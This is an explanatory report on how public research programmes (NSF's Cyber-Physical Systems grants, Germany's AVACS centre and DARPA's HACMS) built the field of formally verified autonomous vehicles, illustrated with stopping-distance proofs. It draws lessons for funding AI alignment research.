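# How public research programmes built the field of verified autonomy, and what that predicts for AI alignment

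## Verified autonomy, and how public research money is given out

Verified autonomy is research and engineering that seeks proofs, or comparably rigorous evidence, that machines that steer themselves, such as aircraft, drones, cars and robots, meet stated safety requirements. Researchers built the field over roughly two decades, largely with public money. In the United States, that money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, and the space agency NASA. In Europe, much of it came from national ministries. Governments now also fund research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers also want assurance about how a machine will behave in situations nobody has tried, so the record of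 verified autonomy is some evidence about what public money can buy in alignment.

### A car that must stop before a wall

Engineers can test whether a car stops in time by driving it towards an obstacle at many speeds and distances on a track, trying many more in simulation, and counting the failures. Each run checks only one case, but formal verification can cover them all at once, using mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every case its model covers.

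Take a car moving at speed v towards a wall at distance d, with brakes that can slow it by at most b. Full braking brings it to rest after v/b seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b), and it can stop in time exactly when

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it is only 30 metres from the wall, no controller can prevent a crash. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) makes the same point about several cars on one road, where even braking cannot prevent a crash if they start with incompatible speeds and distances. A safety proof therefore has to show that the car never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, and the inequality marks where those states begin.

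The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every later step preserves. Here the inequality itself serves as the invariant. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at rate v, so the difference between them stays constant until the car stops. If that difference was zero or more when braking began, the car stops at or before the wall.

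A real controller does not watch the road continuously. It takes a reading, decides, and takes another reading a moment later. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved the result for a controller of this sort, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. If up to T seconds may pass before the next decision, and the car may meanwhile accelerate at up to a, the controller must brake now unless

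d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car travels before the next decision, and the last is its stopping distance from the new, higher speed. With T at a tenth of a second and a at 2 m/s², the 40 metres become about 42.8. Selvaraj and his co-authors left all these quantities as symbols, so a single proof covers infinitely many designs. The proof also holds no matter what software chooses the acceleration the rest of the time, and run-time safety monitors depend on this property.

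The same work contains a good example of what testing can miss. The rule above is cautious because it assumes that the car will accelerate as hard as it can. A more permissive rule replaces a with the acceleration the car has requested. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, 0.2 metres from the wall, and braking gently at 2 m/s², with a full second between decisions. The permissive formula gives a required distance of 0.1 metres, so the controller does not brake harder. But the car needs 0.25 metres to stop at that rate, and it hits the wall. The formula is wrong because it treats the car as reversing after it stops, which puts it back where it began at the end of the second. The fault appears only when a car would come to rest between two decisions, so a long test campaign could easily miss it. Selvaraj and colleagues fixed the rule by treating that case separately, then proved the repaired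 version.

What a proof establishes depends partly on the specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the stopping car, the specification requires zero speed at the wall or beyond it. A car that never moves also satisfies this. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies the same logic to a controller from an open-source self-driving system, therefore pairs a safety property, which must hold after every possible execution, with a property that some execution reaches the desired state. The choice of specification can also be a moral one. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) includes a proof of "passive safety", under which a robot must never be moving when it touches an obstacle. This still allows a person to walk into a robot that has stopped.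 A stronger requirement in the same paper is that the robot also leaves the other party enough room to stop.

The model is a mathematical description of the real system. In the example, speed changes at a constant rate between decisions, and the gap between decisions never exceeds T. Small choices in the model matter. Selvaraj and his co-authors point out that if the model admits only motion lasting exactly T seconds, the faulty permissive rule becomes provable, because the model leaves out every run in which the car stops early. A computer would then certify a controller that drives into the wall, and the proof would be correct for that model.

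Environmental assumptions are the conditions in the outside world under which a guarantee holds. One of them is that the wall does not move. If the obstacle can approach at speed V, the ground-robot proofs require an extra distance of Vv/b. For the car at 20 m/s and an obstacle approaching at 2 m/s, this adds 8 metres to the 40.

The proof also assumes that the tyres grip the road well enough to brake at 5 m/s². If ice cuts the available braking to 1 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 200 metres, and a car that starts braking 40 metres from the wall hits it at nearly 18 m/s, having lost about a tenth of its speed. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is no longer true. Selvaraj and colleagues concede that the proofs are worth only as much as the models and assumptions behind them, and add that real vehicles respond to a braking request with delays and disturbances their model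 leaves out.

Engineers have several ways to deal with the ice, each with a drawback. They can redo the calculation with the lowest braking rate they ever expect, but the car will then drive much more cautiously than it needs to in summer. They can forbid the car to drive itself in freezing weather, which the industry calls restricting its operational design domain. Or they can fit a sensor that detects ice, but the guarantee then depends on the sensor. Testing is still useful because a test on a frozen track needs no model of friction, and it is one of the few ways to discover that the model was wrong.

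### Machines that sense, compute and learn

The stopping car is a cyber-physical system (CPS), a system in which software senses and controls physical equipment. Helen Gill, an official at the NSF, coined the term in 2006. Her talk *From Vision to Reality* (Gill, 2008) defined such systems as physical, biological and engineered systems whose operations a "computational core" integrates, monitors or controls. Her examples included cooperating medical devices, the power grid, cars and airspace management. She stressed the mismatch between computation, which is discrete and logical, and the physical part, which obeys the laws of physics in continuous time. The faulty braking rule is a small example of that mismatch, since all its failures happened between two ticks of the controller's clock.

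Many of these systems now also contain learning-enabled components, typically neural networks, whose behaviour was learned from data. The braking proof takes the distance to the wall as given. Selvaraj and colleagues made this dependence explicit by requiring the part of the car that assesses the traffic situation to supply a stopping point at least v²/(2b) ahead. In a self-driving car, that part commonly relies on a neural network reading camera images. Engineers can specify the brakes in one line, but they can hardly begin to specify this network, because nobody has a formula for what a wall looks like in pixels. In alignment, the difficulty extends to the whole system, because there is no agreed way to express "what the developers and users intend" as something like an inequality between distance and speed.

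### Two ways to steer public money

Research of this kind is slow, and for much of that time it has no customer. Governments have funded it mainly in two ways.

The NSF relies mostly on open calls, in which it publishes a broad theme and researchers propose their own projects. According to the NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a programme officer first checks that a proposal is complete, then usually sends it to outside experts. They may review it individually, as a panel, or both, against published criteria for scientific quality and wider benefit. The NSF calls this merit review. The experts only advise the officer, who also considers factors such as the spread of approaches across the whole portfolio or the need to build up a promising new area. The NSF makes the award if the officer recommends it and the division director agrees.

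DARPA gives much more control to one person, the programme manager. Programme managers conceive a programme, define its challenges and milestones, and typically leave within five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. CRA's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager's account for the Computing Research Association, compares the job with running a university laboratory, except that the manager contracts with whole research groups instead of hiring doctoral students. The manager then makes sure that the groups make progress and work well together. *The DARPA Model*, by another former manager, contrasts DARPA with the NSF because DARPA's managers actively run their programmes and research teams have to meet milestones for the work to continue. DARPA had about $3.5 billion a year to spend on such programmes in 2021. Britain later set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency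 (ARIA) along similar lines.

Suppose a government wanted a production car that could be proved to stop before hitting a wall. Under an open call, a logician might win a grant to improve the theorem prover, a control engineer another to model tyres, and a vision group a third to detect obstacles. All three could do excellent work without ever meeting. A programme manager could write the three jobs into linked contracts, set a date for a demonstration on a real car, and drop any team whose part did not fit. But the manager could also pick the wrong goal, and then everyone on the programme would pursue it. A spread of grants is better protected against that mistake.

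The two arrangements also work on different timescales. André Platzer published the logic behind the stopping-car proof in 2008, the KeYmaera X prover followed in 2015, and Selvaraj and his co-authors applied it to automated driving in 2022. Those fourteen years are nearly three full terms for a DARPA manager. A five-year programme can use a mature tool, but it will struggle to develop one from scratch, and it may depend a good deal on earlier grants that weren't aimed at a particular product.

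The two models have recently become less distinct. In September 2026 the NSF's acting head, Stone, announced that the agency would set some goals itself and back them with prizes and milestone-based payments, while leaving the method to the scientists (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). He also proposed "Golden Tickets", which would let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject, implicitly admitting that committees can be hard on unusual ideas. The NSF had already lowered its minimum from three external reviewers to two reviewers, only one of whom must be external in some cases (McKenzie, 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). In November 2026 the agency backed away, for now, from a White House budget office plan to have political appointees approve grants (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).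 Most of the grants that built verified autonomy predate these changes.

### What counts as transfer

Public funders of applied research usually hope that somebody outside the laboratory will use the results. Transfer here means the use of a publicly funded result in a fielded product, a company's routine work, or a standard or rule. In the stopping-car example, transfer to a product would mean that people can buy cars whose braking controller has a proof behind it. Transfer to routine work would mean that a manufacturer's engineers run the theorem prover each time they change the braking software, even if no customer ever hears of it. Transfer to a standard or rule would mean that a regulator or standards body writes the stopping-distance condition into the requirements for every automated car. One kind of transfer can happen without the others. A company may adopt a tool that isn't in any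 standard, and few companies may choose to follow a method even after it becomes part of one.

Neither a successful demonstration nor a paper with an industrial co-author is enough to count as transfer. The braking proofs are a fair test of this definition because they are about as close to industry as academic work gets. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, helped fund them, and Selvaraj worked at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, while writing his doctorate. But he and his co-authors published proofs about models of a controller, and did not report that the company used the method routinely or put the controller on the road.

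Official figures need the same care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, uses the narrower term "technology transition" for the movement of new technologies from research to military users. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) credits DARPA with some successes, but DARPA had defined and assessed its outcomes so inconsistently that the auditors could not reliably report how 150 completed programmes had fared. In an earlier GAO review, Defense Department programmes that exist specifically to move technology into use reported an average success rate of over 70 per cent. However, about a quarter of the projects had gone to bodies such as test centres for further development, and most of the programmes did not follow a project after handing it over, so the share of projects that were eventually used could be much lower.

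Part of the trouble is a funding gap that the auditors called the "valley of death", according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). Buyers want technology that is more mature than research funders are willing to pay for, so a method can work in the laboratory but go unused because nobody finances the years of engineering needed to make it usable. Proof methods are particularly exposed to this gap because the buyer must adopt the tool, find people who can write specifications, and update the proofs whenever the software changes.

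One way to compare programmes as different as an NSF grant competition and a DARPA contract is to ask who wrote the goal, who selected the projects, who decided what counted as success, and who used the result. These are often four different groups of people, and those who used the result may have had no say in the earlier decisions.

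## The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems programme and its peer review

In 2008 the NSF opened its Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) grant programme. Helen Gill, who had coined the term two years earlier, was one of the two officials responsible for it. The programme ran its own competition until 2025 and paid for a good deal of American university research on verified autonomy. It chose projects by merit review, so its history is some evidence about what happens to a safety field when scientists judge one another's proposals.

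### Three disciplines in one call

The braking rule for the stopping car draws on three subjects that universities mostly taught separately. The speed v and the braking rate b are familiar from control theory, the study of how to steer a physical process by feedback. T, the longest gap between two decisions, belongs to real-time computing, the study of how to guarantee that a program responds before its deadline. The invariant and the proof come from formal methods. Control theorists can solve many problems by assuming that the computer responds instantly, and specialists in program proofs can solve many by assuming that nothing moves while the program runs, but both assumptions are false for the car.

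The NSF's 2008 call for proposals, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, traced the trouble to the mismatch that Gill stressed between discrete computation and continuous physics, which had led engineers to develop software and machinery separately, with different tools. As a result, according to the call, certification had grown to more than half the total cost of a system. Designers left wide margins to stop components from interfering with each other, manufacturers put off even small software changes for fear of side effects, and testing was becoming impractical as systems grew. The NSF wanted a unifying theory that would let engineers guarantee safety and performance by design.

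The call had three themes. "Foundations" covered theories, models and algorithms that treat software and physical motion together. "Methods and Tools" included programming languages and algorithms for formally verifying combined systems. "Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems" covered hardware, operating systems and whole machines, on which researchers could test the theories and tools. A project had to address only one theme, so a team could win a grant for theoretical work without also building a tool.

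The NSF also set out to create a research community. It planned regular meetings of principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, and offered up to $200,000 a year for a "virtual organisation", an online hub where they could share results. The NSF still funds the hub through a $1 million grant to Vanderbilt University, *Virtual Organizations for Cyber-Physical Systems and Smart and Connected Communities*, which runs from June 2026 to May 2029. But King announced in *Important 2026 CPS PI Meeting Information!* that there would be no principal investigators' meeting in 2026, only a series of smaller events.

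It is hard to say how much of the field the programme created. In April 2008, ten months before the first deadline for proposals, the established conferences on real-time systems and on hybrid systems (those that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion) met side by side in St Louis for the first "CPS Week". Gill had been promoting the idea since 2006, so NSF staff contributed to that too. But the researchers were coming together before the grants arrived, and the money probably did more to enlarge the group and hold it together than to create it.

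*Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, by programme officers Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter, puts the programme's total at about $856 million over 1,424 awards from 2009 to 2025. That averages about $600,000 per award, enough to support a professor's research time and perhaps two or three doctoral students for three years. The average project probably received more, because collaborating universities can each receive a separate award for their share. One product of these grants was the control barrier function, a formula that keeps a controller inside its safe region.

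Only universities and non-profit organisations could apply. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers could advise a team or lend it equipment but could not lead a project, so the people most likely to use the results seldom proposed the research.

### How the calls changed

The NSF reissued the call every few years under the same title. Comparing the 2014 edition of *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* with those of 2021 and 2024 gives a fair idea of how the agency's priorities changed. In 2025 the NSF merged the programme into a general computing call, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), known as Future CoRe.

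| Call | Expected yearly budget | Largest possible project | Place of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $30 million | $5 million over five years | Absent from the three themes |
| 2014 | $35 million | $7 million over five years | One question about using "big data" in real-time control |
| 2021 | $32.4 million | $7 million over five years | A core research area |
| 2024 | $30.1 million | $7 million over five years | A core research area |
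| 2025 (Future CoRe) | $280 million, shared by eleven programmes | $1 million over four years | Part of the programme's short description |

NSF included autonomy in the programme from the beginning. In its 2008 call, it hoped for cars that avoid collisions by themselves and robots that search for survivors after disasters. In 2014 it still described autonomous systems mainly as a problem of design and certification, asking for instance how engineers could certify a system piece by piece or run fewer tests without losing safety. By 2021 it had listed machine learning and autonomy among the core areas and asked what verification means for systems that learn from experience. The turn to learning therefore came somewhere between 2014 and 2021, and NSF repeated the 2021 wording almost unchanged in 2024.

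Proof became less central to the programme over the same years. In 2014 the NSF described the programme's goal as developing the science needed to build complex systems "upon which people can depend with high confidence". In the 2021 call, the goal was the research needed to engineer complex systems, "some of which may also require dependable, high-confidence, or provable behaviors". Verification remained a core area, alongside data analytics, networking, privacy and the Internet of Things. In 2023 the NSF opened a separate programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning.

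The NSF became more demanding about evidence. In 2014 it asked researchers to assess all advances in systems engineering with "appropriate benchmarks", but did not name any. By 2021 it required every proposal to include an evaluation plan explaining how the team would validate its ideas and what would count as success. In 2024 it added that the plan should describe specific experiments under realistic conditions, using simulation and prototypes, and it required every project above $600,000 to demonstrate its theory on a prototype or testbed. Yet each team still chose its own measure of success. One group might report how quickly its prover checked a model of a drone, and another how often its controller kept a small car on a track, so a reader could not tell which method worked better.

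In 2014 the NSF introduced a "Transition to Practice" option, which let applicants propose work on moving results into use along with their research. In 2024 it removed the option from new proposals, and teams could then request this money only as a supplement to a project already under way. Reviewers choosing among new projects therefore no longer had these transition plans to compare.

Dubey and colleagues presented the 2025 merger as a sign that the field had matured. The merger loosened the rules for applicants and made grants smaller. The officers announced that the NSF would not enforce any of the earlier calls' special requirements, including the evaluation plan, but applicants were still expected to plan their evaluation. In *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research*, Gigax told them to include quantitative metrics and describe how they would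 validate their work. The officers also advised them to define success clearly and "move beyond simplified examples".

The lower funding limit may matter more. Until 2025, a "Frontier" grant of up to $7 million could pay for logicians, control engineers and vision researchers to work together on one machine for five years. Future CoRe offers at most $1 million and discourages teams from spending more than $300,000 in any year. Teams that want more can apply to Expeditions in Computing, which is listed in the NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026), but they would compete with ambitious proposals from all areas of computing.

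### Who judges a proposal

The NSF has several times changed the number of criteria its reviewers use. It had one in 1951 and eleven by 1974, according to slides from the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), and settled on two in the 1990s. A proposal needs both intellectual merit, which is its potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which are its potential to benefit society, for example through safer cars, better teaching or a more competitive economy.

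A programme officer picks the reviewers. Under the NSF's standard procedure, these were usually three to ten experts in the relevant fields from outside the agency, and applicants could suggest names or ask the officer to avoid someone. The reviewers consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, and whether the team is qualified and has the resources it needs. Each reviewer normally gives a rating and a written explanation. After the decision, the applicants receive the reviews without the reviewers' names.

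The CPS programme officers' advice to applicants gives some idea of why proposals fail. Dubey and colleagues warned that reviewers object to incremental work and to proposals that offer "just" a new AI model or another "framework", a word computer scientists use for almost any collection of software that supports other software. Reviewers also want to see how the parts of a project fit together, who will do what, and how the team will know whether it has succeeded. The officers gave no figures, so nobody outside the NSF can tell how often each complaint leads to rejection.

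A survey of NSF staff suggests that intellectual merit counts for more than broader impacts. The National Science Board, which oversees the agency, published the results in 2025. Of the staff who answered, 61 per cent said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34 per cent weighed the two criteria equally and 5 per cent gave more weight to broader impacts. While 96 per cent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, 53 per cent thought so of broader impacts. The Board's slides give sample sizes of 204 and 232 for the two questions. With about 200 answers, sampling error is about seven percentage points, far too small to explain the 56-point gap between staff who favoured intellectual merit and those who favoured broader impacts. But these were staff from across the NSF describing their own habits. Outside reviewers on a CPS panel may weigh the criteria differently, and people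 who say they weigh two things equally do not always do so.

The Board wants to rename the "broader impacts" criterion "societal benefits" and recruit more reviewers from industry. The second change could be more useful for verified autonomy. An engineer who certifies braking systems will notice that a proposed method needs a tyre model no supplier would provide, and a panel of professors may well miss it.

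After an award, the scientists report on their own work. They send the NSF a report each year and, at the end, a short public account of the results, which the agency posts unedited. Under its review principles, the NSF also prefers to assess wider benefits across many projects at once, since the effect of a single small grant is hard to measure. That is reasonable, but it requires someone to track outcomes across those projects. The Board said the NSF still needed to establish consistent measures for doing so. The CPS officers could give their spending to the nearest $10,000, but they offered no comparable figure for how many of the 1,424 awards led to something engineers now use.

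### Experiments on grant review

Researchers have studied grant review mostly in medicine, where there is more money and better records. None of the studies that follow examined the CPS programme.

Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on novelty, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They recruited 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals on endocrine disease at a leading American medical school. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its medical subject terms that had never appeared together in the published literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because they could see more flaws.

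The study's design supports its finding on expertise better than its finding on novelty. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the difference between near and distant experts' scores on the same proposal comes from the reviewers. Novelty can't be assigned at random, and some of the unusual proposals may have scored lower because they were worse. If the result on expertise carries over to a mixed field like cyber-physical systems, a proposal to improve a theorem prover would get its lowest scores from other logicians, while a control engineer on the same panel might score it higher.

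Novelty may also suffer when reviewers see one another's scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in grant competitions, with 369 reviewers, 97 projects and 761 evaluations. Reviewers first scored a proposal alone. The experimenters then showed them higher or lower scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores lowered their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. Those who saw lower scores also started looking for weaknesses. In a panel, where reviewers hear one another's doubts, this would lower the scores of proposals on which experts disagree, which often include unusual ideas.

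Peer review also seems to recognise quality, up to a point. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer related patents, after controlling for the applicants' earlier record and institution. So reviewers learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed only the grants that scored in the best fifth and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly. Review can evidently separate strong proposals from weak ones, but it is much less reliable at ranking the strong ones, which is most of what a panel has to do when money is short.

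When Stone announced the "Golden Tickets" for single reviewers, he cited a related study, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), which examined more than 100,000 NIH grants up for renewal and found that projects rated riskier on any of four measures were less likely to be renewed. This is also an observational study of medical research, but together with the two experiments it is reasonable evidence that panels lean towards caution. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, accuses the agency of favouring overly conservative research. He concedes that there is no accepted way to measure the quality of scientific output, which makes it hard to prove that a bolder selection would have done better.

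### Theorems and maintained tools

Merit review may steer verified autonomy towards general theorems with small demonstrations, and away from tools that engineers could rely on for years. For example, one team might propose to extend the logic behind the stopping car to vehicles that slide at random on ice, prove that the new rules are complete, and try them on a model car. Another might request the same amount of money to work on KeYmaera X by fixing bugs, writing manuals, making the prover faster and answering questions from engineers at car companies.

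The proposal on ice offers new knowledge, which most NSF staff say they weigh more heavily. The maintenance proposal is incremental almost by definition, and its strength is in broader impacts, the criterion that nearly half the staff find unclear. The CPS calls also disfavoured work as specific as a braking proof for one manufacturer's car. From 2008 to 2024 the NSF asked for principles that hold across applications and "abstract from the particulars" of any one system, and the officers' advice for 2025 still discouraged foundational proposals whose only contribution is to a single application.

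The programme did do a good deal to encourage shared tools. Methods and Tools was one of its three original themes, and the NSF asked for tools that were open, worked together and allowed "community use". For ten years applicants could request transition money. In 2024 the NSF had a separate review criterion for projects whose main product was a testbed. The team had to show how it would attract users from outside its own organisation, not just assert that others would find the testbed useful. A similar criterion for provers would have helped the maintenance proposal a lot, but Future CoRe abolished all such special criteria in 2025.

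Limited budgets are also a simpler explanation for small demonstrations than reviewers' taste. A grant of $200,000 a year will pay for students and a model car, but not for a fleet of real cars, safety drivers and a test track. The officers' plea to move beyond simplified examples suggests that reviewers already find the demonstrations too small.

Settling the matter would require comparing the scores of theoretical and tool proposals of similar quality, including rejected ones. The NSF keeps reviews confidential, and no such comparison exists for this programme. An outsider could at least go through the public list of awards, pick the projects that were meant to produce software, and check how much of it still runs five years after the grant ended. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim. Reviewers judge a plan before the work starts, mainly by the new knowledge it could produce,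 and the grant ends after three or four years. The makers of a successful tool then have to propose something new to get money for its upkeep.

### Two reviews instead of three

On 1 December 2025, the NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff across the agency, cut the number of reviews from three to two. An internal review may replace one of the two only in "rare circumstances", when an officer has tried and failed to get both from outside. Officers may now recommend an award without a panel discussion if the written reviews support it. When panels meet, most of their summaries should be no longer than five sentences. According to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, the new rules took effect on 15 December.

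The memo's main argument is that the agency lacked capacity. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals and cancelled panels, the agency had fewer people, and it had to commit most of its 2026 budget by the end of September. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, reported that by February 2026 staffing was at 65 per cent of its level a year earlier. NSF managers also said that reviewers were hard to find for small research communities and fast-moving subjects. Verified autonomy fits both descriptions. A proposal on proofs for neural networks in aircraft may have only a few dozen qualified readers, many of them former colleagues of the applicant. The leadership also argued that programme officers usually know enough to make a sound recommendation with fewer reviews.

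McKenzie reported some critics' concerns that the changes might make the NSF worse at picking the best proposals. According to AIP's *The Week of Dec 22 2025* (2025), critics also said the changes could be politically motivated. The research office at Monmouth University warned applicants that a single hostile opinion would carry more weight with fewer reviewers, and that a clear fit with the programme would count for more than speculative promise. It added that an internal reviewer would also consider the NSF's own priorities.

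The critics have some statistical support. If reviewers' scores scatter independently around a proposal's true merit, the error in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviewers, so going from three reviews to two increases it by about 22 per cent. Chance already had a large effect when proposals had more reviewers. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon sent 150 NSF proposals to new reviewers, whose scores would have reversed the decision on roughly a quarter of them.

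The end of compulsory panels is harder to judge. If Lane and her colleagues are right that criticism sways reviewers more than praise does, an officer who reads the reviews separately could be kinder to unusual proposals than a panel would be. However, the same memo removed a safeguard for such proposals, because panel members can no longer ask to discuss a low-scoring one that the officer has set aside. A reviewer who thinks the others have misunderstood a good idea has lost the chance to say so, unless the Golden Tickets restore it. The NSF was still piloting ways to rescue unconventional proposals in August 2026, according to the University of Kentucky, and it is too early to see any effect on what researchers produce.

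### Twelve years of AVACS

Germany funded the same kind of research differently. From 2004 to 2015 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of basic research, supported a single centre called AVACS (Automatic Verification and Analysis of Complex Systems). It joined the universities of Oldenburg, Freiburg and Saarland with the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The DFG funds such centres for up to twelve years in four-year blocks, and outside experts decide before each block whether the work should continue. Peers judged the plans, as at the NSF, but they judged a whole programme of connected projects three times in twelve years, so the leading scientists could spend the years in between on research.

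They divided the problem by type of system: real-time systems, hybrid systems, and large systems of many cooperating parts. The groups shared examples from trains, cars and aircraft, so researchers could apply a solver from Freiburg and a proof method from Oldenburg to the same problem. In the American programme, only the largest grants made this possible, and for five years at most.

The stopping-car proof comes partly out of this centre. Platzer wrote his doctorate at Oldenburg with AVACS support and published his logic in the centre's fifth year. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, then applied it to a railway protocol in which a control centre tells each train how far it may go. A train at position z with speed v, which must not pass the point m, can stop in time exactly when

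v² ≤ 2b(m − z).

If d is the remaining distance m − z, this is the condition for the car and the wall. By then Platzer had moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where the NSF helped fund the work that led to KeYmaera X. German block funding helped produce the theory, and American grants helped turn it into a tool that engineers at a Swedish company could use.

One success is not enough to conclude that block grants are better. A young researcher in Munich with a good idea about verification could not have joined AVACS as easily as one in Ohio could have applied to the NSF. If the founders had backed the wrong methods in 2004, the centre would have been slow to find out. There is also no way to compare AVACS with what German research would have produced without it.

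After twelve years of funding, a gap remained between AVACS's research and its practical use. The DFG offers extra grants for taking results to companies, and AVACS researchers used one to work with BTC Embedded Systems, an Oldenburg firm that sells testing software to the car industry. They applied the centre's methods for solving equations to a modest but practical task, finding the parts of a C program that can never run so that test engineers don't waste time trying to reach them.

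## DARPA's HACMS programme and the hack-resistant helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, paid researchers to rebuild the software of drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles so that hackers could not take control of them. DARPA hired one team of professional hackers to try to break into every vehicle, whereas the NSF had let each team choose its own measure of success.

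Kathleen Fisher, a programming-languages researcher from Tufts University, started HACMS as a DARPA programme manager. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a retrospective by three of the programme's managers, names two existing pieces of software that were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. They were seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, which translates source code into machine instructions. Public research bodies in Australia and France had developed both, with computer-checked proofs of correctness. HACMS could put verified software on a helicopter in less than five years partly because other governments had already paid for the slowest part of the work.

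### A quadcopter for researchers and a helicopter for Boeing

DARPA divided the programme into three 18-month phases and gave its air team two aircraft. The first was a small quadcopter with open-source software, which any HACMS researcher could study and change. The second was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly itself or carry pilots. Its software was proprietary, so only Boeing's engineers worked on it. Researchers tried out their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then used the successful ones on the helicopter.

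This arrangement brought a likely user, Boeing, into the project as a partner from the start. In the NSF's programme, a manufacturer could only advise a university team. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the project, and the other partners were the software firm Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian developers of seL4. The project was worth US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. That was more than twice the largest grant the NSF offered for cyber-physical systems.

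The hackers, called the Red Team, came from the non-profit engineering laboratory Draper, the security company AIS and Oxford University. They assessed the original vehicles and then the rebuilt ones at the end of each phase, usually for six weeks. They had the source code and design documents and could attend design meetings, but they were not allowed to attack the vehicles physically and had to assume that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA focused on remote attacks because an enemy could use them on many vehicles at once.

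The Red Team compromised the original helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the air team's own account. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) adds that the testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. Boeing's engineers had believed it was immune to such attacks, according to *HACMS*, a later DARPA case study.

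### Restricted languages and a proved kernel

Many break-ins exploit a program that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. If a program reserves room for 100 characters and stores 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next, which may be data that controls the program. In C, the usual language for flight software, programmers must prevent this themselves. Galois therefore designed a more restrictive language, Ivory. In Ivory, every array has a fixed length, a program cannot calculate its own memory addresses, and it cannot take more memory from the general pool while it runs. A compiler turns the Ivory program into C.

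Fisher explained in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that restricted programming languages generated the flight-control code together with proof obligations, which are statements that someone must prove before trusting the code. The restrictions make many of these statements easy to prove. For instance, if every array has a known length, a tool can check that no index goes past the end. On the quadcopter, the researchers replaced about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code.

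The seL4 kernel protected the new code from the old. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an error there can undo every other protection. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need this control, in about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers proved that the C code does only what its specification allows. They also proved that a program running on seL4 can never gain more access than the system's policy gives it, or alter data that the policy doesn't allow it to change. Another proof covers secrecy, but not information that a program might leak through the timing of its actions.

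Klein and colleagues described how Boeing's engineers used these guarantees. The helicopter's flight computer flies it, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The engineers first moved the mission computer's old software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This alone added no security, but it let them divide the software into separate compartments. They then rewrote the critical compartments and left the camera software on ordinary Linux. The Linux compartment could send messages to the mission software, which checked them, but it had no access to the encryption keys and could not communicate directly with the flight computer. A hacker who took over Linux could therefore do little more than send false camera data.

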